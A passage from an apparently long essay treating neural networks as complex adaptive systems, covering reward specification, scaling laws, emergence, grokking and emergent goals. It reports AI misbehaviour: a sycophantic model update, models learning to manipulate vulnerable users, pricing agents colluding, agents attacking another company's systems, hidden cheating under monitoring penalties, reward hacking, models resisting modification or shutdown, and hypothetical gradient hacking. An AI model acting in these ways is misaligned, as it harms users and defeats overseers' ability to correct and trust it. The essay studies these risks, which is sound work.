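They predict from it that optimisers will end up at the edge of explicit rules. Suppose a factory earns more with each tonne it produces, each tonne releases a kilogram of some pollutant, and the law allows 100 kilograms a day. The most profitable legal output releases exactly 100. If the pollutant becomes harmful at 95, the factory does harm every day without breaking the law. A factory that wasn't maximising profit might happen to stay well below the limit, so a small mistake in the rule matters much more when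 somebody is optimising against it.

The mathematical version of this is a theorem that a bounded linear problem always has a best solution at a corner of the permitted region. LaCroix and Bengio acknowledge that more complicated problems can have their best solutions in the interior, and training a neural network is such a problem. They therefore add an informal test for companies. If a company could earn more with one of its legal constraints removed, it must already be at the edge of that constraint, and large companies' lobbying suggests that many are.

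Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare reward functions to incomplete contracts. An employer cannot write a contract that covers everything an employee might do, because nobody can foresee or describe every situation. Courts, professional customs and ordinary decency fill the gaps. A reward function has gaps too, but an AI system doesn't automatically have anything to fill them.

LaCroix and Bengio propose relying less on explicit rules. They argue that because deep learning has succeeded at tasks, such as translation, that people could not reduce to a manageable list of rules, broad principles interpreted by human judges may also govern companies better. Later evidence on reward models makes this approach look less promising for AI. A reward model is an implicit specification of this kind, learned from examples of human judgement, and optimisers exploit it too. Its boundaries are less sharp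 than those of a list of rules, but it becomes unreliable for answers unlike its examples. LaCroix and Bengio also left out the differences between companies and learning systems. At least one is relevant here, which is that a company can lobby to change the rule, whereas a model in ordinary training can only change its answers.

### Users who like agreement

After a developer releases a model, people's responses to it can become the next measure. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

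The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI believes that this reward weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also included other changes. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks the combination may have made the model more sycophantic.

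OpenAI's standard tests found no problems, and users in a trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead based on the other results. User approval failed as a measure twice, first in shaping the model and then as part of the evidence that the model was good.

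This was less clearly a feedback loop. The users didn't change their behaviour in response to the measure, as Lucas's households would have, and OpenAI withdrew the update before another round of training could build on it. A loop would have required users to grow fonder of flattery, or the model to become more flattering with each new batch of ratings.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulation. The models learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well towards everyone else. Such a fault would barely change an average over all users. Because the users were simulated, the experiment does not show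 how many real people would respond in the same way.

### Models that learn from other models

Developers train new models partly on text from the internet, and older models write a growing share of that text. Model output can also enter training through human raters, who may use language models to do their work. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in a 2023 study that between 33% and 46% of workers on one paid summarising task had used a language model to do it.

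Training repeatedly on such output can cause model collapse, in which variety shrinks from one generation of models to the next, starting with whatever was rare. Suppose a rare word makes up 1% of some real text, and a model learns from a sample of 100 words. The sample has about a 37% chance of not containing the rare word. If it doesn't, the model never produces the word, so the next model, which learns only from this model's output, can't learn it either. Common words rarely disappear this way.

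In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, fine-tuned the next copy on that text, and repeated this for several generations. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10% of the original data in every generation, the models deteriorated much less.

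Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers do not usually throw away their old data. In the simplest case that they analysed, fitting a straight-line relationship, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replace the last. If the data accumulate instead, the original data stay in the pool and each new batch is a smaller share of it. The error after n generations is then

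first-generation error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

and this sum never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations there are. Their experiments with language models and other generative models showed the same pattern, with collapse when data were replaced and none when they accumulated.

Keeping real data prevents the runaway version of this loop, at least in the conditions that Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied. Developers can do this because a file of old text doesn't change as newer models add to the internet, whereas a fishery's managers cannot keep a copy of the original fish stock. Developers may still find it hard to get new human text, since software cannot reliably tell it from generated text. Generated text isn't always harmful. Developers have deliberately used it to train models to reason, usually after checking it, and these checks add information that the earlier model did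 not supply.

### Agents that respond to each other

Agents can also adapt to one another without further data from people. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs compete on price in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to collude, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival's price cut with a temporary cut of their own.

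Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found something similar with language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Pricing agents based on GPT-4 quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level, and small differences in the wording of their instructions changed how high the prices went. Assad and colleagues (2024) provide evidence from outside the laboratory in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, which studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software, so testing it at a single station would have shown no problem.

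In August 2026, METR published an investigation of a July incident in which AI agents from OpenAI, working together during an evaluation, attacked another company's systems. Incidents like this make interaction between agents a practical concern, but the pricing studies measure it better because they compare interacting agents with non-interacting ones.

### Whether the loops belong to the network

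A critic can object that most of these loops run through markets, users and companies. On this view, a neural network doesn't become a complex system by being placed inside one, just as a calculator on a trading floor doesn't become one.

One way to test the objection is to replace the network with something simpler and see whether the difficulty remains. It often does. Calvano and colleagues' programs were not neural networks but looked up prices in a table and adjusted the entries as they learned, and they still colluded. The loss of rare words depends on repeated sampling and would also affect a table of word frequencies. A recruiter with a bad test can over-optimise a score too. The objection therefore seems right about the origin of most of these difficulties.

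It is wrong about the hidden cheating that Baker and colleagues found, where the measure, the penalty and the model that adapted to them were all inside one training process. Better networks may also make the outside loops worse, because a network, unlike a table of prices, can work out which 2% of users are open to manipulation.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, avoid the objection by starting with a broader claim, that AI systems, their development and their surroundings are complex when taken together. They are concerned with harm that spreads. One large model may underlie thousands of products, so a single fault can appear in all of them at once and cause failures that look independent but aren't. A product that works in isolation poses less risk than one connected to a power grid or a stock exchange.

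Kolt and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators be able to act early and on a large scale, revise their rules as information arrives, and sometimes intervene on incomplete evidence. Much like LaCroix and Bengio, they prefer open-ended standards to detailed rules meant to cover every case. The recommendation to act on incomplete evidence resembles the more general advice to start with strong oversight. It depends on the argument that when harm multiplies, so does the damage from waiting, whereas the burden of a precaution usually just adds up. If a problem doubles every week, a regulator who waits four weeks faces one 16 times as large.

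The argument is sound for loops that amplify, but many loops die out, like the side effects in the previous section when k × s is below 1, and waiting for better evidence then does much less harm. Kolt and colleagues' own example of house prices is a loop that dies out. Algorithms that predict prices can influence asking prices, which then feed into later predictions. But in a 2022 study of the property website Zillow, which Kolt and colleagues cite, Fu, Jin and Liu found that disturbances to this loop were short-lived, because buyers and sellers had information of their own and did not simply accept the estimate. A regulator would need to know which kind of loop it was facing, and it could not infer that from the fact that the whole arrangement is a complex system.

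## Predicting what a larger or longer-trained network will do

Training a large network is expensive, so developers want to predict the result beforehand. They can forecast its average loss well, but they have more trouble forecasting whether it will have a particular ability, such as adding three-digit numbers, or whether a second training run would turn out like the first. Steinhardt writes in *Complex Systems Are Hard to Control* that emergence makes behaviour hard to predict as a system evolves. He means abilities and habits rather than the loss, so good forecasts of the loss don't refute him.

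### Average loss

Language models predict text better when developers give them more weights, more data and more computation. The improvement is smooth enough for researchers to describe it with simple formulas called scaling laws. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that performance on all kinds of tasks correlates with predicting text, so it is useful to forecast the loss, which measures a model's prediction error.

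In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with ten times as many weights had a loss about 16% lower, whatever size they started from, provided that data and training time did not hold it back. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of weights, N, and the number of tokens in the training data, D:

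loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. With 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 2.58. Using ten times as many of each takes roughly 100 times the computation and lowers the loss to about 2.13, which removes half of the loss above 1.69. The loss is the average of −log(probability of the correct token), so the model's typical probability for the correct token rises from about 8% to about 12%.

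The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth as much computation. Ecologists and economists rarely extrapolate that far accurately.

However, a scaling law holds only for the training methods used to derive it. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that developers with more computation should spend most of it on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues matched their training schedules to the amount of data and concluded that data should grow as fast as model size. Their model with 70 billion weights outperformed an older one with 280 billion.

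The loss is also an average over every token, so it can hide a large change in a rare skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on arithmetic, and the model's probability for those tokens rises from 10% to 90%. The loss falls by ln(9) ÷ 10,000, or about 0.0002, which is too small to notice in a total of 2.13.

### A particular ability

Wei and colleagues, who popularised the narrow use of "emergent" in 2022, plotted accuracy against scale on many tests. On some tests, accuracy stayed near zero across several model sizes, then rose sharply, which the scaling laws had not predicted. Krakauer and colleagues cite a test of three-digit addition on which a model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

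Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often produces the jump. Many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds independently with the same probability, the chance of getting all ten right is that probability to the power of ten:

| Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all ten succeed |
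|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

A model that improves steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 still looks incapable, and most of the visible progress comes at the end.

The same arithmetic can remove the jump in addition. If every answer had three digits and the model got each one right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. Accuracy per digit would then rise by about 19 percentage points for each doubling in size between the two smaller models, and by about 13 points for each doubling between the two larger ones. (Real sums can have four digits, and errors may not be independent, so this only shows that the published scores are compatible with steady progress.)

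Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules that give little or no partial credit. With more gradual measures, they mostly found smooth improvement. A small test can also make gradual improvement look sudden. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test with 100 questions.

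This explains many jumps well, but they can still be harmful and hard to forecast. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Small forecasting errors also compound over many steps. If a forecaster expects a success rate of 0.95 per step and the true rate is 0.97, they will predict 60% on a ten-step task when the result is 74%. On a 100-step task, they will predict 0.6% when the result is nearly 5%. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some real discontinuities could exist, and Krakauer and colleagues note that other studies have questioned how generally the smooth curves hold.

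OpenAI had mixed success in predicting GPT-4's abilities from those of smaller models. It predicted GPT-4's success rate on some programming problems using models trained with at most one thousandth of the computation. But it also reported that larger models had been getting worse at judging whether a bet was sensible based on its expected value rather than its outcome, and that GPT-4 reversed this trend.

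Lu and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Krakauer and colleagues, offer another explanation. Larger models get predictably better at using examples in a prompt, and further training makes them better at following instructions. A test of legal reasoning or arithmetic might partly measure these two general skills. If so, forecasters could predict many abilities by measuring a few underlying ones.

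The dispute matters for control because unwanted behaviour can also appear as models get larger. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), Steinhardt cites experiments by Pan and colleagues in which reward hacking sometimes appeared abruptly as models grew. In those cases, a developer who tested only the smaller models would have missed it.

### Abrupt change during training

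A single network can also change suddenly as it trains. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes an example from OpenAI's original GPT. To test whether the model could judge the tone of a sentence, researchers checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "very positive" or "very negative" as the continuation. At some point in training, its score jumped. Here too, the test may exaggerate the change, because a shift from 49% to 51% in favour of the right continuation turns a wrong answer into a right one.

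The best-known case is grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2021. They trained small networks on artificial problems in arithmetic and logic. After about 1,000 training steps, the networks answered every training example correctly but failed on new ones. Their performance on new examples improved substantially only after about 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by 1 million. Researchers usually plot training steps on a logarithmic axis, which makes the rise between 100,000 and 1 million steps look much quicker than it is.

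A network can continue to change after it has fitted its training data, and scoring can't explain why. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network that had learned to add numbers on a clock face. The network had gradually developed a method that worked for all numbers while still relying on memorised answers, and its performance on new examples jumped when training removed those answers. Someone who measured the right internal quantity could have predicted the jump, but Nanda and colleagues found that quantity by first working out how the finished network did the task.

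Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for sudden change in a model with 3.6 million weights that learned to write in the style of Shakespeare, one character at a time. During training, they tracked the average length of the words it produced, how many were real, and how varied its vocabulary was. They also compared the word counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events. These measures changed together early in training, as random fragments gave way to words, although the loss curves showed nothing unusual. The change was visible without a logarithmic scale.

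Hong and Hong regard their measures as an answer to Schaeffer and colleagues because the measures are continuous and have no pass mark. But a word counts as correct only if every letter is correct, so for a five-letter word, raising the chance of getting each letter right from 50% to 90% raises the chance of getting the word right from 3% to 59%. The study also used one very small model and one small body of text, so it is weak evidence about when a large model will acquire an ability that people care about.

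The study of correlated neurons described earlier, *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, found a sharper internal change. In a three-layer network that learned to recognise handwritten digits, several measures of how the neurons were connected peaked together at around step 100. The loss fell quickly and smoothly until then, and slowly with fluctuations afterwards. A higher learning rate made the change happen earlier, but the size of each batch of examples made no difference. The change faded in larger networks, whereas a phase transition in physics gets sharper as the system grows. This is some evidence against expecting the largest models to have the most dramatic transitions.

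### One training run and the next

In 1961, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printed number, 0.506, that the machine had stored as 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while and then produced completely different weather. This sensitivity limits forecasts of next month's weather, but we can still predict that January will be colder than July.

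Training a network is similarly sensitive to small changes in its starting conditions. Developers set the starting weights at random, using a number called the seed that determines those weights and the order of the training examples. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), Summers and Dinneen changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The resulting networks differed about as much as networks trained with different seeds. They had similar overall accuracy but disagreed about individual images.

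Networks with different weights can behave the same way. In the toy network with output w₁ × w₂, swapping the starting values of 1 and 2 also swaps the final weights, but the trained network outputs 6 either way. A large network has an enormous number of equivalent arrangements of its weights, so a developer who can't predict a weight may still be able to predict what the network does.

One network's score can be a good guide to how others trained the same way will do on familiar kinds of examples, but a poor guide to how they will do on unusual ones. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of Google's BERT language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on sentences like those in training. They scored between 0% and 66% on pairs such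 as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second does not follow from the first.

The same effect can make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small models on artificial tasks with many random seeds. On some tasks, each run either learned a method that worked or failed almost completely, and larger models succeeded more often. Suppose 10% of runs succeed at one size, 40% at the next and 80% at the one after. The average improves smoothly, but someone who trains one model of each size might see two failures and then a success, and conclude that the ability appeared suddenly.

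Small models are cheap to train repeatedly, and some of the results are reassuring. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal and colleagues repeated the pretraining of small language models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, and found mostly consistent training with a few outliers. Companies rarely repeat their largest runs because each costs so much, so they know least about run-to-run variation in the models they sell.

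### Emergence as a simpler description

Krakauer and colleagues think that the argument over jumps does not settle whether a system shows emergence. Their test, described earlier, is whether a simpler description of the whole still predicts its behaviour, and a system can pass it without changing suddenly. A program that lacks its final control loop fails, and works once the loop is added, but they would not call that sudden improvement emergence.

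They say that the term typically applies when at least some of these conditions hold:

- adding more parts produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description;
- the system passes rapidly from one phase to another, and the new phase needs a new description;
- the system compresses what it has learned and uses the compressed version;
- it finds a small set of new building blocks that can encode many regularities;
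- it can use what it learned on one task to do another.

They also doubt the comparison with phase transitions. Water boils as one quantity, temperature, rises, whereas "scale" stands for billions of interdependent weights, a huge body of text, or both, even if a graph plots it as one quantity. A test score describes only outward behaviour, so it can't show that the network has reorganised internally. Their example of weak evidence is double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. Ordinary polynomial regression can show the same pattern.

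Abilities are also harder to call emergent when a system learns them. A crystal gets its properties from many simple, nearly identical atoms, and nobody designed quartz to produce a voltage when squeezed. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which take much of their structure from a complicated environment. Training adjusts each weight of a language model individually to fit text that already contains grammar, facts and worked sums. If training copies an ability from that text, "programmed" may describe the result better than "emergent". The case for emergence weakens as the text describes more of the world.

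Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence for emergent abilities in language models incomplete, but they don't rule such abilities out. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, although nobody had given it a board. That representation would be a compressed model of the game, but a later study described it as a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the network relies on it. They are more persuaded by unpublished work on an image network, in which the peak of double descent coincided with a change in the statistical pattern of the weights.

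On this account, emergence supplies "levers for control and design", meaning a few large-scale quantities that a person can act on. The toxic-character feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o comes close to being one, since they could use it both to predict misbehaviour and to change it. Scaling laws also leave out the individual weights and predict the loss from two totals. But developers train for a low loss, so Krakauer and colleagues might call that designed rather than emergent.

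A quantity can predict an outcome well and still be a poor means of controlling it. The money supply predicted national income until central banks tried to control it. Similarly, a warning feature could stop predicting a model's behaviour once a developer trains the model to suppress that feature. When Baker and colleagues penalised visible plans to cheat, those plans became a less reliable sign of cheating. Controlling a network this way requires a variable that still predicts its behaviour after developers train against it.

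### Critical dynamics in networks and brains

Some researchers propose distance from a critical point as a variable of this kind. In a deep network, each layer can enlarge or shrink the signals that pass through it. If each of 50 layers multiplies a small difference between two inputs by 1.1, the difference ends up 117 times as large. If each multiplies it by 0.9, about 0.5% of it remains. The critical point lies between these cases.

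Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, measured how close 80 image classifiers from the past decade were to the critical point. More accurate networks tended to be closer. In their statistical models, closeness explained 32% to 50% of the variation in accuracy, while measures of size explained 7% to 20%. They also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with a penalty for moving away from the critical point. It became more accurate, and its accuracy was highest at the critical point. They conclude that brains and artificial networks share critical dynamics as a principle of intelligence.

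The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because all 80 networks were on the side where signals grow. The better ones were nearer to the critical point but not at it. Engineers have also long chosen starting weights to prevent signals from exploding or vanishing, because either problem makes a network hard to train. Successful designs should therefore cluster near the critical point even if they resemble brains in no other way. The training experiment is better evidence that criticality itself helps, but it used a small, easy task.

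The evidence that brains operate near a critical point is contested. Much of it consists of power laws in recordings of neural activity, where a burst twice as large is rarer by the same factor at every scale. Touboul and Destexhe showed in 2010 that ordinary random processes can produce similar statistics.

Vock and Meisel also attribute model collapse to a loss of criticality, and report that maintaining criticality reduces the collapse. This can't be the whole explanation, because even a table of word frequencies can lose its rare words, as noted earlier. Keeping a network near the critical point may help it learn, but can't restore words missing from the data.

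None of this makes networks harder to control. A developer can move a network towards or away from the critical point by rescaling its weights or adding a penalty to the loss, whereas a doctor has much less control over a brain.

### A steady index and a sudden score

Measurements from 2026 show that predictability depends on the choice of measure. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses Epoch's data up to December 2025, estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so at that rate the best score would have reached about 166 by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, scored 167, according to Epoch's page on the model. However, the trend does not always hold, as the same analysis found that progress became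 about 90% faster after April 2024.

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score from a leading model was 0.5% at the launch in March 2026. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, which used memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. Both results came out on the same day, so the difference reflects the harness and not a further gain in the model. Only the 62.7% is comparable with other companies' scores.

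A forecaster who extended the March score in a straight line would have been badly wrong. The jump looks smaller if one treats the scores as success rates and takes the logarithm of success divided by failure. The scores then become about −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5, a rise of roughly one unit a month throughout. But three scores are too few to establish a trend, and nobody could have known in March that this scale would work. The steady rise in Epoch's index is consistent with the jump, because an average of many tests can rise smoothly while individual tests go from nearly impossible to nearly solved at different times.

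### Complex systems as a reference class

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a group of similar cases whose outcomes they know. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), Steinhardt suggested complex systems as a reference class for future AI and said researchers had given them too little attention. In *Anchor Weights for ML*, he gave current machine-learning systems a weight of 4, complex systems 3 and thought experiments 2. His other comparisons, including evolution, the economy and humans, had a combined weight of 1.7, so complex systems made up about a quarter of the total. One commenter objected that such weights mean little without a specific question, since future AI will resemble humans in some respects and not in others. The same objection applies to complex systems, whose record of resisting change, for instance, does not help predict whether a test score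 will jump.

Steinhardt argues for expecting emergence because it is common in other fields. In *Appendix More Is Different in Other Domains*, he gives examples from several sciences, especially biology, which he considers the closest to machine learning because evolution and gradient descent both assemble simple parts in complicated ways. For example, a small molecule can't store a genome, but a long strand of DNA can. He says these examples changed his views about as much as the history of machine learning did.

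The examples show that emergence happens in many fields, but not how often. Estimating its frequency would also require counting cases in which an increase in scale brought no qualitative change, as when a warehouse doubles in size and holds twice as much. Without those cases, the reference class cannot be used to estimate the probability that the next increase in scale will bring a surprise.

Viewing neural networks as complex adaptive systems does yield some predictions that extrapolation does not. In 2022, Steinhardt predicted that trends would break more and more often. He gave four examples, dated to around 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and acknowledged that he might have selected them unevenly. The examples are also of different kinds: one is cheap data storage making machine learning practical, and another is grokking in a small network. A fair test would be to choose a list of measures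 in advance and count the breaks each year. Epoch's index had at least one break, in 2024, but from then until September 2026, extrapolating the trend would have predicted it well.

Although he advocates the complex-systems view, he also expected some regularities to survive. He thought machine learning would be more like biology than economics, because researchers can run controlled experiments quickly, and he proposed checking after five years whether the field had found robust patterns that lasted through repeated abrupt changes. Scaling laws are a good candidate for such a pattern so far.

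Comparing neural networks with other complex adaptive systems is most useful for deciding how confident to be in a prediction. It gives a developer reason to test a larger model for new behaviour even when every smaller one passed. AI Safety Book's *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, part of the website for Hendrycks's textbook, makes this point about scaling up a safe system, but adds that starting from one is still better than building a large system from scratch. However, a developer who expects surprises still doesn't know which behaviour to test for or at what size it will appear, and almost any outcome can be counted as confirming that expectation.

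Steinhardt's riskier prediction is that networks will come to resist change and develop their own goals. In 2023 he considered both uncommon, and there was too little of a trend to predict either by extrapolation.

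## Goals that no one specified

An ant colony can find the shorter of two routes to food even though no ant compares them. In 1989, Goss and colleagues gave Argentine ants a bridge with a short branch and a long one. These ants leave a scent as they walk and tend to follow the strongest scent. If the short branch takes one minute to cross and the long one takes two, an ant on the short branch returns after two minutes instead of four, so it marks its branch twice as often. The next ants follow the stronger scent and add to it, until most ants use the short branch.

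Steinhardt calls results of this kind emergent goals, and his other examples include building nests and protecting the colony. But when Goss and colleagues opened the short branch only after the ants had settled on the long one, the ants mostly stayed on the long branch, where the scent was already strong. A person who wanted the shortest route would have switched. The colony has a mechanism that usually produces short routes, but it doesn't pursue them by other means when that mechanism fails. It is also useful to test whether organisations and neural networks still reach a result when circumstances change.

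### What organisations pursue

Steinhardt takes some of his claims about organisations from John Gall, the American paediatrician who wrote *The Systems Bible*. Gall held that systems develop their own goals as soon as they exist, that these goals take priority over the official purpose, and that systems tend to grow and encroach on their surroundings. His book is partly satire and relies on anecdotes. Steinhardt also cites managers who launch a product to win promotion and then abandon it, and concludes that organisations commonly act to preserve and enlarge themselves.

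In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman reported that 148 of 175 American federal agencies that existed in 1923 were still there fifty years later. In 2002 David Lewis found that more than half of the agencies created between 1946 and 1997 no longer existed by 1997. A high survival rate would not show that agencies preserve themselves, because legislators may still want what they provide.

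An organisation can outlive its original purpose without acquiring a goal that nobody chose. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began as a campaign against polio, and its leaders chose to turn to birth defects after the vaccine arrived.

Steinhardt's best example is the Covid-19 pandemic. For parts of it, society behaved as if it were trying to keep the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects) close to 1. When cases fell, people took fewer precautions and infections rose again, which made people more careful. Nobody wanted a reproduction number of 1, but this feedback pushed towards it and partly offset official measures. Steinhardt offers no measurements, but the mechanism is clear. People could also offset a measure in a different way, for example by meeting at home if a government closed restaurants.

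### Compulsions and groups of neurons

Ants and employees adapt on their own. An ant turns towards a scent, and an employee notices what earns promotion. An artificial neuron doesn't adapt on its own, because its weights change only when the training software changes them. As mentioned earlier, Steinhardt replied that groups of neurons might still come to act like agents.

Steinhardt draws a comparison with obsessive-compulsive disorder. People with the disorder may wash their hands for hours, give reasons why they must, and sometimes resist treatment. Steinhardt describes this as a subnetwork of the brain that has both agency (the compulsion) and self-preservation (the reasons). He argues that if the human brain contains such subnetworks, artificial networks may develop them too.

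Psychologists have a more ordinary explanation, which is that washing relieves the fear of contamination and the relief reinforces the washing. Someone who always washes also never finds out what would happen if they didn't, so the fear persists. In the standard behavioural treatment, the patient touches the feared object and then refrains from washing. The fear this causes is enough to explain why a patient might resist treatment, without supposing that part of the brain is defending itself. Many patients also recognise that their fears are exaggerated and ask for help.

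The comparison does show how a behaviour can persist by controlling what the learner experiences. This can't happen in pretraining, where a network's outputs don't affect which text comes next, but it can in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own answers. If a model gives a better kind of answer only once in a million attempts, and training includes 10,000 attempts, there is about a 99% chance that the better answer never appears and so is never rewarded. The disorder is therefore a reasonable analogy for a habit that reinforcement learning fails to correct, but weak evidence for a group of neurons that protects itself.

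### Why gradient descent removes harmful parts

Evolution can favour a part that harms the whole, such as a gene that harms its carriers, if the part is copied often enough. A parent normally passes each of its two versions of a gene to half its offspring. Suppose one version reaches 90% of the offspring but causes the parent to have 20% fewer of them. While that version is rare, it becomes 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44 times as common in the population each generation.

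Ordinary training has no equivalent of this copying. Gradient descent changes each part of a network according to its effect on the loss. Suppose the target is 1 and the network outputs 1 + 0.4g, where g is the strength of some unwanted part. With g = 0.5, the output is 1.2 and the squared error is 0.04. The slope of the error with respect to g is 2 × (1.2 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.16, so a descent step with a step size of 0.5 reduces g to 0.42. After 20 steps, g is about 0.015.

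AI researchers use the term gradient hacking for a hypothetical case in which part of a network steers training to preserve its own aim. In Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), Beren Millidge argues that this is probably impossible under an idealised form of gradient descent with fixed training data, mainly because gradient descent adjusts the whole network at once. If the 0.4 in the example is also a weight, its slope is 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the connection shrinks along with the part. In a larger network, gradient descent also changes the part's inputs and the later layers that use its output.

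Millidge also considers whether a harmful part could survive if weakening it beyond some point would disable a useful ability. Gradient descent calculates only the effect of a tiny change from the current weights, so it would weaken the part anyway, and later steps would then repair the damage. A part also gains no protection from having lowered the loss in the past. Looser methods of optimisation, including genetic algorithms, accept any change that helps overall. If a mutation adds a useful part that lowers the loss by 5 and a harmful one that raises it by 2, such a method may keep both, whereas gradient descent strengthens the first and weakens the second.

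Real training differs from this ideal in ways that could leave some shelter:

- Developers usually cap the size of each update. If a weight of 1,000 can change by at most 0.001 per step, it needs a million steps to reach zero.
- Each update averages over a batch of examples, so a slope of 0.3 on one example can cancel a slope of −0.3 on another.
- Training moves slowly where the loss is nearly flat.
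- Some designs deliberately block gradients from reaching certain parts.

Millidge thinks that developers could spot most of these problems without understanding the network in detail, but that cancellation within batches would be hard to detect. Training has some memory, contrary to his assumption, because popular methods keep running averages of past slopes. Curvature can also affect where training goes, which he assumes it does not, because steps are large enough at the edge of stability, described earlier. Neither correction gives a harmful part an obvious way to survive.

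His view rests partly on his failed attempts to build small gradient hackers by hand, and he says these failures may only show that he was not creative enough. He also limits the argument to training in which the model can't influence its future data. This excludes reinforcement learning, where the comparison with compulsions works best.

### Unwanted aims that lower the loss

The selection argument applies only to parts that raise the training loss. In the example above, suppose the rest of the network outputs 0.8, so the total is 0.8 + 0.4g. With g = 0.3, the output is 0.92 and the slope for g is −0.064. Gradient descent now strengthens the part until g reaches 0.5 and the error is zero, regardless of what the part would do on inputs that never appear in training.

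The standard example is a game-playing agent that Langosco and colleagues trained with a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It overcame obstacles on the way, so it passes the test that the ants failed, but nobody had specified the goal it was pursuing. The network needed no mechanism to protect this goal during training, because running to the right and fetching the coin earned the same reward. Placing the coin at random during training would have removed the ambiguity.

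A model that behaved well in training to avoid being modified would be harder to correct. Its training loss would be low, so gradient descent would change it little. Language models have sometimes acted to avoid modification or shutdown. However, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ambiguous instruction seems to explain at least one such finding.

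Training can weaken aims like this. Developers often add a small penalty that shrinks all weights, so parts of the network that contribute nothing tend to fade. An unwanted aim is therefore more likely to last if the weights that produce it also help the network perform well in training, as they did in the coin game. Steinhardt's conjecture is more plausible if the aim persists because it is useful in training than if a group of neurons protects itself against training.

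### Learned search and planning

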